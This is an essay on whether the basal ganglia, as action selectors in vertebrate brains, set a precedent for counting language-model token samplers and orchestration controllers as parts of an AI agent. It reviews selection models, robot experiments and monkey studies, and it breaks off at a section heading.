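# Basal ganglia action selection as a precedent for counting selection mechanisms as part of an agent

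## The argument from the basal ganglia and the terms it uses

The basal ganglia are connected clusters of nerve cells, called nuclei, beneath the cortex in vertebrate brains, and no one disputes that they are part of the animal. Many neuroscientists think their main function is action selection. On this view, other parts of the brain produce candidate actions, and the basal ganglia select which one controls the body.

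AI agents built on language models contain software whose work looks similar. A token sampler uses the model's scores to choose the next word or piece of a word. An orchestration controller selects which model, tool or candidate output the agent uses next. It is less obvious that these mechanisms are part of the agent. The language model's computation ends with a set of scores, and one can see everything after that as something engineers do to the output from outside. The basal ganglia look like a precedent against that view, because they also select from what other parts produce and are plainly part of the animal.

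### Competing actions in an animal

In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let rats forage in an open arena for standard pellets and chocolate ones, which the rats reliably preferred. The researchers then added a robotic predator that surged forward when a rat approached the chocolate. The rats kept foraging but shifted towards the standard pellets. When the robot lunges, approaching the chocolate conflicts with escaping. The experiment leaves open what resolves this conflict, since Kim and colleagues recorded from the amygdala and a region of the prefrontal cortex, not from the basal ganglia.

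Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, defined a selection problem as one that arises whenever two or more competing systems seek the same limited resource at the same time. They imagined an animal that can only feed, drink or escape, and can do only one of these at a time. The strength of support for each behaviour, its salience, depends partly on the world outside, such as whether food is in sight, and partly on the state of the body, such as how low its energy reserves are. The animal should eat while feeding has the most support, switch to drinking when thirst becomes more pressing, and abandon either at even a fairly weak sign of danger. To compare the behaviours in this way, the animal needs a common scale for their salience.

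Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the basal ganglia compare competing proposals from systems spread widely through the brain. A proposal is a candidate action, word or plan that is active but has not yet taken effect. A mechanism like this is called a selector, because it settles which of several competing proposals gets control of a shared output. Redgrave and colleagues also wrote that selection at one level or another probably goes on throughout the brain, and that much of it emerges from the activity of whole circuits, with no separate component that does the selecting.

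The basal ganglia are nuclei deep in each hemisphere, between the neocortex and the movement networks of the brainstem. Their main input nucleus is the striatum. Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues (2023), in *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, list its inputs as nearly the whole cortex, parts of the thalamus (a relay in the middle of the brain), the amygdala and the hippocampus. In primates, the output nuclei are the internal segment of the globus pallidus (GPi) and the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr). Neurons there fire steadily and inhibit their targets, which include movement areas in the brainstem, as well as the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex. According to the selection theory, an action goes ahead when the basal ganglia lift this inhibition from it, which neuroscientists call disinhibition. All classes of jawed vertebrates have these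 nuclei, with much the same cell types and wiring, and the nuclei evolved before the cortex. So a candidate action need not originate in the cortex. By Coizet and colleagues' account, when a predator attacks a feeding animal, brainstem structures can send the striatum a signal for defence, and the feeding has to stop before the defensive action can start.

### One step of a language agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) follows a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. The model receives a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). In the paper's toy version, the context is the three tokens "refund", "order", "please". The network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the toy vocabulary has four, each standing for a move the agent could make.

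The network condenses the context into a list of numbers, here (1.0, 0.5), and compares it with a learned list for each token to produce a raw score, called a logit. The token that looks up the order has the learned list (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The logit is 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification, and −1.0 for denying the request.

Here the network's computation stops and the token sampler takes over. It turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

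pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a number called the temperature. With T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy sampler takes the top token every time. A random one lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token on whose stretch the number falls. A draw of 0.70 lands between 0.637 and 0.839, and the agent escalates the case, although looking up the order was three times as probable.

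The probability of a lookup falls to 0.453 when the temperature is raised to 2, and rises to 0.869 when the temperature is lowered to 0.5. The logits are the same throughout, so a setting outside the network changes what the agent tends to do. Other common settings remove all but the most likely tokens before one is sampled.

Only the chosen token joins the context, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. The cycle repeats until the output, such as a request to query the order database, is complete. The orchestration controller then parses this text into an action, runs it, and adds the result to the material it uses to build the next context. Depending on how engineers wrote it, the controller may also check the action against a required format, retry, block it or stop.

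A controller like this often receives only one proposal, but others choose among several. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one model proposes N actions at every turn, each a tool call containing shell commands, and a second model selects the one to run. The second model picks calls that edit a file or run a test much more often than a uniform random choice would, so the agent executes fewer malformed or empty calls.

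### The argument in steps

The argument from precedent needs four premises.

1. The basal ganglia select among proposals that arise elsewhere in the brain.
2. The basal ganglia are part of the agent, the animal that acts.
3. They are part of the agent because they select.
4. Token samplers and orchestration controllers do the same job in an AI agent.
5. So token samplers and orchestration controllers are part of the AI agent.

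This argument is reconstructed from published parts that no known author has combined in this form. Roboticists have used models of the basal ganglia as selectors for years. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes how one such model controlled a small robot, the Khepera, and produced coherent sequences of behaviour under a wide range of conditions. This is a precedent for a design, but it leaves open what counts as part of the robot. The philosopher Cameron Buckner comes closer by treating language models as components of a larger cognitive architecture rather than as whole minds, but the human faculty Buckner considers is inner speech.

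Premise 1 is false if the basal ganglia only adjust how an animal carries out actions that other areas have chosen. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* sorts most current theories into two opposing camps, divided over whether the output selects actions or modulates features of a movement, such as its gain. An online textbook chapter, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia*, favours the view that the nuclei weight many movements in parallel and areas further downstream make the final selection.

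Premise 2 is hard to deny if it is about the whole animal. It would be false if "agent" meant something narrower, such as only the processes that weigh reasons and form intentions, and the basal ganglia just served those processes.

Premise 3 is false if the basal ganglia are part of the agent for some reason other than selecting actions, perhaps because they are living tissue of the same body or because they learn from the animal's rewards. Their role in selection would then have no bearing on whether they are part of the agent, and the comparison would not support counting software as part of an agent if the software shared only that role.

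Premise 4 is false if the software lacks something essential to the biological job. A controller that runs whatever single action arrives does not select, and a random draw may not count as settling a competition. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that sampling makes a model's output vary, but the system does not deliberate, evaluate alternatives or commit itself to one of them, even when a reasoning model generates several candidates and keeps the most consistent. This would distinguish samplers from the basal ganglia only if the basal ganglia deliberated and made commitments, and it would be odd to say that a few nuclei do so by themselves. Keshet's conditions apply to whole agents. If they are right, they threaten the conclusion rather than premise 4, because there is no AI agent, in the sense that matters for moral responsibility, for a sampler to be part of. The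 conclusion needs a less demanding sense of "agent", close to the one in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where an agent is a computational entity that uses a language model as its central decision-making component to select and carry out actions toward a goal.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 3 explains why one particular selector is part of one kind of agent. To cover samplers, the argument needs a general rule that whatever selects among an agent's proposals is part of that agent, and that rule is wrong as stated. If an architect draws up three designs and the client picks one, the client has selected among the architect's proposals without becoming part of the architect. The same is true of a person who approves one of several plans from an AI agent. The obvious repair is to restrict the rule to selectors inside the agent,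 but then the argument has to assume that the sampler is inside the agent, which is what it was meant to show.

### A weak and a strong use of the precedent

The precedent also has a weak use, which avoids this gap. It shows that being a separate selector does not exclude a thing from the agent, since the basal ganglia are a separate selector and are still part of the agent whose proposals they select among. This counters the objection that a sampler cannot be part of the agent because it is separate from the network that scores the tokens and merely picks among them. That objection assumes that a separate selector always lies outside the agent, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that.

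The weak use needs premises 1 and 2. It does not need an account of why the basal ganglia are part of the agent, and the software has to resemble them only enough for the same principle to cover both. The weak use also depends somewhat less on how the dispute in neuroscience is resolved. If the basal ganglia turned out to select very little, another selector in the brain could replace them in the argument. That selector would have to be a distinct component, however, and Redgrave and colleagues suspected that much of the brain's other selection happens without one.

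On the strong use, being a selector is enough to make something part of the agent. This requires a repaired version of premise 3 as a general rule. It also requires premise 4 to hold in detail, because any difference between the two jobs might matter. Someone can accept the weak use and still hold that samplers are outside the agent, for instance because engineers can swap one sampler for another without retraining anything.

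### How engineers define an agent

Many engineers already talk as if selection mechanisms were part of the agent, at least when those mechanisms are controllers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's parameters and Σₜ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as routing and scheduling. Model and scaffold together determine what the agent does. An orchestration controller is control logic, so under this definition it is part of the agent.

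Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, also describe an agent as a scaffold around a language model. They argue that because the scaffold prepares the model's inputs and turns its outputs into real actions, a bare model's answers about a hypothetical situation are poor evidence of what an agent built on it would do. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* treats the whole implementation as the agent because that is what developers specify, build and evaluate.

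These definitions draw the agent's boundary in different places, so an argument like the one from the basal ganglia is still needed to settle the matter. Ren and colleagues count tools as part of the scaffold but leave out the working context, because an agent typically discards it when a task ends. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also combines model and scaffold in the agent, but assigns tools to the environment, so that every agent in its experiments faces the same tools and the researchers can trace differences in performance to the model or the scaffold. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, include the grader, the program that scores the agent's answers, among the agent's components. Each boundary suits the work it was drawn for, but an argument from precedent has to give a reason for drawing it in one place rather than another, and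 convenience is not enough.

The definitions are also less helpful for samplers than for controllers. Ren and colleagues do not name the sampler. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* counts token-level choices as part of the model's share of the agent's policy, whereas Hydari and Iqbal draw the sampler, which they call the decoder, as separate from the model, with both inside the orchestration loop. Hebbar and colleagues define the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code and not model output. A sampler is fixed code, but this definition covers it only if one has already decided that it is part of the agent.

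## How the basal ganglia could select among competing actions

The selection problem that Redgrave and colleagues defined is easiest to see in an animal's muscles, because a rat needs the same legs to approach food and to run from danger. They also applied the definition to brain systems, which may compete for attention or memory. Separate competitions can take place for different groups of muscles, so most people can chew while walking. Other combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, are possible but unwise. Selection therefore has to happen at several levels. The highest level selects the general course of action, such as getting food, a middle level selects the movements that will serve it, and the lowest selects which muscles contract. Each decision reduces the number of competitors at the level below.

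### Three ways to settle a competition

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order of priority. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers, each linking sensors to motors to produce one behaviour. A higher layer can replace a lower layer's output with its own, but not the reverse. These robots react fast and do well if they have few goals. But the designer has to rank the behaviours in advance, and a suitable ranking gets harder to find as the robot becomes more complex. Redgrave and colleagues also thought that adult vertebrates select more flexibly than a fixed ranking allows.

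Mutual inhibition can select an action without a ranking of the competitors or a single component that does the selecting. Each competitor inhibits all the others and excites the shared output. A competitor with slightly more support inhibits its rivals more strongly, which weakens their inhibition of it, so its lead grows until it is the only one active.

A simulation in *SYDE 556/750*, the lecture notes of a course on modelling nervous systems, shows one difficulty with selection by mutual inhibition. Four groups of simulated neurons inhibit each other, and each group also excites itself. The inputs to two of the groups start at 0.5 and 0.4 and then swap. With strong self-excitation, the network keeps selecting its first winner after the swap, even though the other group now has the larger input. Weaker self-excitation reduces this problem but slows the network's response, and a good setting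 is harder to find when there are more actions.

Mutual inhibition also needs a lot of wiring. Each of n competitors has to connect to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) connections, or 90 for ten competitors. With a central switch, each competitor needs one connection to the switch and one back from it, which makes 2n connections, or 20 for ten competitors. An eleventh competitor adds 20 connections under mutual inhibition and 2 under a central switch. Redgrave and colleagues argued that evolution should usually favour the design with fewer connections, because neural activity uses a lot of energy.

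This count leaves out the wiring inside the switch, which still has to compare its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia do this through mutual inhibition, using short internal connections, so the switch reduces the number of long connections between distant parts of the brain. Prescott suggests in *Modelling Natural Intelligence* that the need to limit wiring may have forced vertebrates to evolve central selectors as their brains grew. Jellyfish and their relatives largely lack specialised selectors.

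Redgrave and colleagues gave a second reason for a central switch. Evolution can modify a separate selector without disturbing perception or movement, and can modify perception or movement without disturbing the selector. If selection instead emerges from a whole network, a change to some other function can upset it.

### What a good selector needs

Redgrave and colleagues set out what a central selector has to do. The requirements don't mention neurons, so they can also serve as a checklist for other mechanisms:

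- Salience has to be a common currency for all the competitors.
- Switching should be clean. A competitor with a slight edge should win quickly and decisively.
- Losers should not distort the winner's action. They may stay active, but they should not affect the movement.
- The winner should persist. An animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty could otherwise take one bite, become slightly less hungry, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back. Ethologists call this dithering.
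- Experience should be able to change the priorities, which evolution has only partly set.

A selector that works on salience needs no information about what each action is. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) state in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* that genes and learning determine how salient an option is, and that the selector uses only the resulting salience. Salience therefore reflects more than urgency. Grooming, for example, is rarely urgent but must sometimes be selected.

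How the brain might represent salience is less certain. Redgrave and colleagues cited a theory that the pattern of activity across a group of neurons carries the content of a signal, while the overall intensity carries its importance. Some support came from monkey motor cortex, where the size of the group's response influenced when the animal moved but not where.

The requirements of persistence and clean switching also conflict. Persistence protects the current action from its rivals, but too much of it prevents a clean switch when circumstances change, as in the simulated network that stayed with its first winner.

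### Where the proposals come from

Redgrave and colleagues used the term "command system" for any brain system that can specify an action, and held that they probably exist at all levels of the brain, not only in the cortex. One example is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards a stimulus. Some of its output neurons have two branches, one to the brainstem areas that produce the turn and one to the thalamus, which projects to the striatum. Many of the cortex's connections to the striatum are likewise side branches of fibres on their way to movement areas. In the selection theory, then, the basal ganglia receive a copy of the command and control whether the original takes effect, without the original having to pass through them.

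Experiments on rats support this wide view of where proposals originate. Rats without a cortex still eat, groom, mate, turn towards stimuli and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. In non-mammalian vertebrates, the main pathways into and out of the basal ganglia connect them with the midbrain. Redgrave and colleagues inferred that the basal ganglia may first have selected between midbrain systems, and that the cortex later added new competitors.

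Researchers have also used drugs to remove the inhibition that the basal ganglia normally exert on the colliculus. A rat in this state turns towards and tries to bite anything that touches its whiskers, and it doesn't get used to the touch as a normal rat would. Yet it has no trouble coordinating its head and mouth to find and bite a moving object. At least for this behaviour, circuits outside the basal ganglia work out the movement, and the basal ganglia affect whether it happens.

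### From steady inhibition to release

Because the output nuclei steadily inhibit the movement areas, a command system that becomes active cannot yet move the body.

Its signal also reaches the striatum. According to Houk (2007), in *Models of basal ganglia*, each of the striatum's main neurons receives nearly 20,000 different inputs from the cortex. Most of these neurons are inactive at any moment, and they fire only when many inputs arrive together. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, suggest that this could filter out weakly supported proposals.

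The direct pathway runs from the striatum straight to the output nuclei. Striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons for a particular action, which then stop inhibiting their own targets, and this releases the action. The release is focused because the striatal neurons for each action act mainly on the output neurons for that action.

A second input nucleus, the subthalamic nucleus, has the opposite effect. It excites the output nuclei across many actions at once, which strengthens the inhibition on all of them. The route from the cortex through the subthalamic nucleus to the output nuclei skips the striatum, so neuroscientists call it the hyperdirect pathway. Redgrave and colleagues cited evidence that this excitation arrives before the focused signal from the striatum. They proposed that the early excitation briefly interrupts the current action, which would help a new one take over.

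The two effects together produce a contrast. Broad excitation raises the output for every action, and focused inhibition lowers it for the best-supported one.

The indirect pathway begins with a different population of striatal neurons, which inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus (GPe). The GPe normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so when the GPe stops firing, the subthalamic nucleus becomes more active and excites the output nuclei, which increases the inhibition of movement. Houk explains that in the older standard model, the direct pathway starts wanted actions and the indirect pathway suppresses unwanted ones. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, instead assigned selection to the direct pathway and the subthalamic nucleus, and treated the route through the GPe as a control pathway that keeps the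 selection working properly.

The output nuclei also inhibit parts of the thalamus that exchange excitation with the cortex. Releasing an action lets this loop run, which strengthens the cortical activity that supported the action. Humphries and Gurney (2002), in *Basal ganglia-thalamocortical loop model of action selection*, added the loop to the 2001 model. The extended model could select actions of lower salience, separated winners from losers more sharply, and was less likely to let a brief rise in a rival's salience interrupt the current action. The loop is one way for the brain to meet the requirement of persistence.

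### Three actions in the 2001 model

*Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021), a retrospective, describes the 2001 model as influential. The model reduces the circuit to a few numbers for each action. The salience of action i is a single number sᵢ, and one unit in each nucleus represents all the neurons there that deal with that action. Each unit's activity ranges from 0 to 1.

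The lecture notes in *SYDE 556/750* give the original connection strengths and thresholds. Once the activity has settled, the model obeys these equations, in which λ is the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger that modulates the striatum:

Direct pathway: Dᵢ = max(0, (1 + λ)sᵢ − 0.2)

Indirect pathway: Iᵢ = max(0, (1 − λ)sᵢ − 0.2)

Subthalamic nucleus: Nᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − Gᵢ + 0.25)

Broad excitation: E = 0.9 × (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

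GPe: Gᵢ = max(0, E − Iᵢ + 0.2)

Output nuclei: yᵢ = max(0, E − Dᵢ − 0.3Gᵢ + 0.2)

E is the same for every action, whereas Dᵢ depends on action i's own salience. When the output yᵢ is low, action i can go ahead. When three actions all have zero salience, each has an output of 0.17, which represents steady inhibition in the model.

Suppose an animal's saliences are 0.8 for escape, 0.5 for feeding and 0.2 for drinking, and dopamine is at the normal level of λ = 0.2. The direct pathway for escape carries 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.76. Solving the equations for the subthalamic nucleus and the GPe together gives a broad excitation of 0.66. The output for escape is then 0.66 − 0.76 − 0.12 + 0.2, which is slightly below zero, so the unit is silent and the animal can run. For feeding, the output is 0.66 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.2 = 0.26. This is above the resting level, so feeding is inhibited more strongly than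 if nothing had been competing.

| | Escape | Feeding | Drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct pathway, λ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| GPe, λ = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Output, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Output with no dopamine, λ = 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Output with high dopamine, λ = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The GPe inhibits the subthalamic nucleus more as more actions become active, so the same circuit can handle different numbers of competing actions. Cutting the GPe's connection to the subthalamic nucleus raises the broad excitation from 0.66 to about 2.0, far more than the direct pathway can cancel, and no action is selected.

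The model does not always fully select the action with the highest salience. If every salience is half as large, escape leads by the same ratio, but its output is 0.09, so the model only partly releases it. Selection is also incomplete when two strong actions have similar saliences. If feeding rises to 0.75 while escape stays at 0.8, their outputs are 0.12 and 0.07 respectively. Both are below the resting level, but neither is below 0.05, the threshold that Humphries (2003), in *High level modeling of tonic dopamine mechanisms in striatal neurons*, used to count an action as selected. Without the loop through the cortex, then, the model does not switch cleanly when a decision is close.

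Dopamine changes how easily actions are selected. It strengthens the striatum's response in the direct pathway and weakens it in the indirect pathway. With no dopamine, all three outputs in the example are above the resting level and the animal does nothing. At a dopamine level of λ = 0.6, escape and feeding are both released at once. Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002), in *The robot basal ganglia*, described selection at high dopamine as promiscuous and the competition at low dopamine as stiffer. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II*, reported parallels between their model and the behaviour of animals at various levels of dopamine activity.

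Humphries doubted that dopamine acts by multiplying a neuron's inputs, as in these equations, because as few as 4 per cent of the relevant contact sites on striatal neurons receive dopamine, by one estimate. Humphries instead modelled dopamine as changing the steepness of the neuron's response, and ran 14,641 simulations across different saliences, dopamine levels and settings of the new mechanism. The model could still select actions and switch between them, and it still selected nothing without dopamine. It worked well only for part of the range of settings, so the result depends on some details of the biology that nobody had measured.

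### The model in control of a robot

A model that selects between numbers might still fail when it controls a real body with noisy sensors and actions that take time. To test this, Prescott and colleagues connected the model, including its loop through the cortex, to a Khepera robot in their 2006 study. The robot is six centimetres across and has wheels and a gripper. They based its task on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The rat first keeps close to the walls, and later fetches food from the middle and carries it to a corner to eat. Small cylinders replaced the food, and lit corners replaced the nest.

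Five programs competed for control of the robot's wheels and gripper: seeking a cylinder, picking one up, seeking a wall, following a wall and depositing a cylinder. At every step, each program calculated the movement it would make and its own salience, a weighted sum of sensor signals and two internal variables called hunger and fear. Hunger grew with time and fell when the robot deposited a cylinder, while fear faded the longer the robot spent in the arena. Some programs could also raise their own salience partway through a task, for example while the robot backed away from a cylinder to make room for its arm and could no longer detect it.

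The basal ganglia model received the saliences and not the movements. Its output for each action, yᵢ, set a gate, eᵢ = 1 − yᵢ/c, limited to values between 0 and 1, where c is the output at rest. The robot multiplied each program's motor commands by its gate and added up the results. It carried out a single action when one gate was open and the rest were closed, and a mixture of two movements when two gates were partly open.

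In a typical run at λ = 0.20, the robot looked for a wall and followed it. After about 50 seconds, with fear falling and hunger rising, it switched to searching for a cylinder. It then picked one up, carried it to a wall, followed the wall to a lit corner and put it down. This sequence came from repeated competitions between actions, whose saliences changed as the robot moved and sensed new things, and was not planned by a program.

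In the 2024 study, Prescott and colleagues varied the level of simulated dopamine (λ). They first tested the model without the robot, with two active competitors. The share of competitions with one clean winner peaked at about λ = 0.22. They also measured persistence by letting one action win and then raising the salience of a rival. The rival needed at most 176 per cent of the winner's salience to take over.

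They then ran 90 robot trials of two minutes each at 18 dopamine levels. A trial succeeded if the robot reached and followed a wall and later delivered a cylinder to a lit corner. All 30 trials between λ = 0.20 and 0.28 succeeded. Every trial at 0.12 or lower and every trial at 0.46 failed.

With low dopamine, the gates opened only partly, so the robot moved slowly. At λ = 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial even though its drives were strong enough to make it act. Actions also ended too early. In 80 per cent of trials at λ = 0.12, the robot failed to raise its arm after trying to pick up a cylinder. It then detected its lowered arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended.

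With high dopamine, losing actions leaked into the winner's movements. The robot often missed the cylinder it was trying to grasp, and sometimes repeated the same failed attempt again and again. It also became less persistent, switching between actions more often. The task takes at least seven bouts of behaviour, but successful trials at λ = 0.40 and 0.43 took 21.3 on average. When the researchers forced the winner's gate fully open and the others shut, the average was 9.2, so the leakage had caused most of the extra switching. For example, while the robot followed a wall, a slight pull towards searching for cylinders could make it lose contact with the wall. The salience of wall-following then collapsed, and the robot switched to another action.

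The failures resemble some effects of dopamine in animals and people. Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum loses dopamine, makes movements slow and hard to start, and drugs that promote dopamine activity can increase switching between behaviours. This resemblance supports the model, although a different mechanism might produce the same symptoms.

The robot tests are good evidence that a circuit arranged like the basal ganglia can select actions well enough to run a simple body, but weaker evidence that a rat's basal ganglia select actions. The researchers adjusted the salience weights by hand and wrote the five competing programs themselves, so only the simulated nuclei and their loop were modeled on the brain. This version of the robot also could not learn, and its weights stayed fixed, so the trials did not test whether the selector's priorities can change with experience. Redgrave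 and colleagues had suggested that dopamine signals might allow such changes by making striatal connections modifiable.

### Selection in other parts of the brain

Redgrave and colleagues argued that the basal ganglia do not do all of the selecting. They expected much of the rest to resemble selection in some invertebrate circuits, where a small change in input or in a chemical signal makes the same neurons switch from one movement to another. It is hard to identify which neurons in such a circuit do the selecting, because they also generate the movement. A rat's head and mouth movements are still coordinated when its basal ganglia output is disrupted, which is another sign that other circuits settle many details of an action. Even in the robot model, part of the competition took place outside the basal ganglia, in simulated thalamic circuits that inhibited one another.

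In this theory, the basal ganglia have the narrower job of arbitrating between systems that lie far apart in the brain and need the same resource. If the theory is right, the basal ganglia are the kind of distinct selector that the argument from precedent depends on.

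## Whether the basal ganglia choose actions or shape how they are carried out

Simulations and robots show that a circuit wired like the basal ganglia can select actions. Premise 1 of the argument from precedent is that the basal ganglia do this in animals, which many neuroscientists doubt. They accept that the basal ganglia affect movement but think other parts of the brain select which movement to make.

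### Four possible jobs

Suppose a monkey can reach for a target on its left or one on its right. The output of its basal ganglia could affect:

- **Choice:** which target the monkey reaches for.
- **Urgency:** how long it deliberates before it commits to a target, whichever target that turns out to be.
- **Vigour:** how fast, how far or how often it moves once it has committed.
- **Steering:** the path its hand takes from moment to moment.

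The basal ganglia select actions in the sense premise 1 requires only if they choose which actions are carried out. In *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor*, Dudman and Krakauer (2016) argue that they mainly affect how actions are carried out. They propose that the basal ganglia evolved from a circuit that commanded simple movements directly into one that controls the vigour of movements commanded elsewhere.

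Researchers can test these accounts by silencing the output nuclei or stimulating part of them.

| Job | Expected result of disturbing the output |
|---|---|
| Choice | Reaches to the wrong target, a bias towards one target, or two movements at once |
| Urgency | Earlier or later decisions, whichever target the monkey prefers |
| Vigour | The same targets at the same decision times, but faster, slower, larger or smaller reaches |
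| Steering | The same target, but a path that bends when the disturbance arrives |

Urgency can also affect choices indirectly, because a monkey that hurries makes more mistakes. A bias towards one target is therefore better evidence for selection than a general loss of accuracy. The basal ganglia could do several of these jobs, perhaps with different neurons.

### Monkeys that guess where the counters will go

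The neuroscientists David Thura and Paul Cisek used a task that spreads a decision over time, so they could record which brain areas track the evidence while a monkey is still deciding. Fifteen counters start in a circle on a screen. Every 200 milliseconds, one jumps to a target on the left or the right. The monkey has to move a cursor to the target that will end up with more counters, and it can do this at any time.

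The evidence at each moment can be expressed as the probability that a given target will win. If five of the first six counters have gone left, the left target needs three of the remaining nine to win. If every jump is equally likely to go either way, the chance of this is 1 − (1 + 9 + 36)/2⁹, or about 0.91. If the first six have split evenly, the left target's chance of winning is 0.5.

A monkey that waits sees more evidence but takes longer to finish the trial. Once it has chosen, the remaining counters jump faster, every 150 milliseconds in "slow" blocks of trials and every 50 in "fast" blocks. A monkey that chooses after one second, with ten counters still to jump, saves half a second in a slow block and a second and a half in a fast one. The monkeys made hastier decisions in fast blocks. In both kinds of block, they accepted weaker evidence as a trial went on.

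Thura and Cisek explain this with an urgency signal that rises during each trial and is higher in fast blocks. Suppose the activity of each target's neurons equals the evidence for that target multiplied by the urgency, and the monkey commits to a target when this activity reaches 12. The monkey then needs evidence of 6 when the urgency is 2, but only 3 once the urgency has risen to 4. The urgency multiplies the evidence for both targets equally, so it affects when the monkey commits without favouring either target.

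Recordings from single neurons were consistent with this account. In the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex, which help to control reaching, the activity of many neurons changed with the evidence as the counters jumped. It also grew with time and was higher in fast blocks. About 280 milliseconds before the hand moved, it reached roughly the same level whatever the evidence or the block. Thura and Cisek take this to be the moment of commitment.

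In the GPi, one of the output nuclei, neural activity barely reflected the evidence until that moment, and in the GPe it did so only weakly. Instead, many neurons in both areas steadily increased or decreased their activity over time, and their activity differed between fast and slow blocks as an urgency signal would. Thura and Cisek concluded that the cortex weighs the targets against each other while the basal ganglia supply a growing push to commit.

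The same urgency may also affect vigour. The monkeys reached faster in fast blocks and after late decisions, when urgency should be high. Their eye movements were also faster in fast blocks, although eye movements did not affect the reward.

Some researchers instead interpret the rise in cortical activity as the brain adding up evidence until it has enough. Cisek's group tested this by showing people moving dots and inserting brief pulses of extra motion. A pulse affected people's choices only if it came within a short window, but if the brain were adding up all the evidence, the pulse should count whenever it came. This dispute continues but matters less for premise 1, because the GPi carried little of the evidence under either interpretation.

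The GPi did begin to signal the reach's direction around the time of commitment. Thura and Cisek propose that one target's lead in the cortex eventually becomes large enough to engage direction-specific neurons in the GPi, and that feedback between the two areas then completes the decision. This makes it hard to say which area settles the competition, because the cortex determines which target is ahead but the basal ganglia may help turn that lead into a commitment.

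*Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* reports a similar order of events in another monkey experiment. Signals for the coming action appeared in the globus pallidus 30 milliseconds later than in the cortex, but signals for the action's goal showed no such delay. This is consistent with the cortex specifying the movement, though the basal ganglia could still take part in choosing the goal.

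Both experiments also gave the monkey options that the same few cortical areas can represent. The basal ganglia might do little to choose between two reaches with one arm but still choose between distant systems, such as those for feeding and escape.

### Silencing the output nucleus

If the output nuclei hold back every action until one is selected, silencing those nuclei should release every action at once. In the Khepera robot, all five programs would then drive the wheels simultaneously.

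*Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010) describes an experiment in which two monkeys learned to make sequences of four out-and-back reaches to visual targets. Some sequences followed a heavily practised order, and others were random. Researchers then silenced the motor part of the GPi with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The reaches became slower and less accurate in extent, by almost the same amount in both kinds of sequence. The monkeys still performed the familiar order fluently, anticipated its next target, and tended to reproduce it in random trials. *Sequential motor behavior and the basal ganglia*, which used a similar approach, reports preliminary results that cast doubt on whether these circuits play a major role in selecting the movements of short, familiar sequences.

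The vigour account predicts these results and others that Dudman and Krakauer describe. Earlier work in monkeys found that most changes in GPi activity happened during a movement, and that disturbing the GPi mainly changed how the movement unfolded. In mice, suppressing striatal neurons during a movement slowed it. In another experiment, researchers stimulated striatal neurons during either relatively fast or relatively slow joystick movements. The mice learned to change their speed, but other features of the movement showed no general change.

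The GPi results are strong evidence against the simplest selection theory, in which the output nuclei alone keep unwanted reaches from happening, but weaker evidence against the basal ganglia having any role in choice. A target on the screen showed the monkeys where to reach, so there may have been little competition between possible reaches. The drug also left the other output nucleus, the SNr, untouched.

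Mirzazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A computational model of cortico-basal ganglia circuits for deciding between reaching actions*, try to explain why inactivating the GPi slows movements without disrupting decisions, even though stimulating the basal ganglia can bias choices. They suggest that decisions emerge from a loop through the cortex and basal ganglia, with every region contributing. The loop can still settle on the action with the most support after losing one region, but stimulation that favours one action can bias the choice wherever in the loop it is applied.

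They built a simplified neural network with such a loop and an urgency signal in its basal ganglia. Inactivating its GPi had little effect on decisions when the sensory evidence was strong, but stimulating the GPi neurons for one choice biased the outcome. The model shows that the two findings are compatible. It also suggests that researchers should silence the GPi when the evidence is weak, because a small contribution from the basal ganglia would matter more then.

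### Evidence that the basal ganglia affect choices

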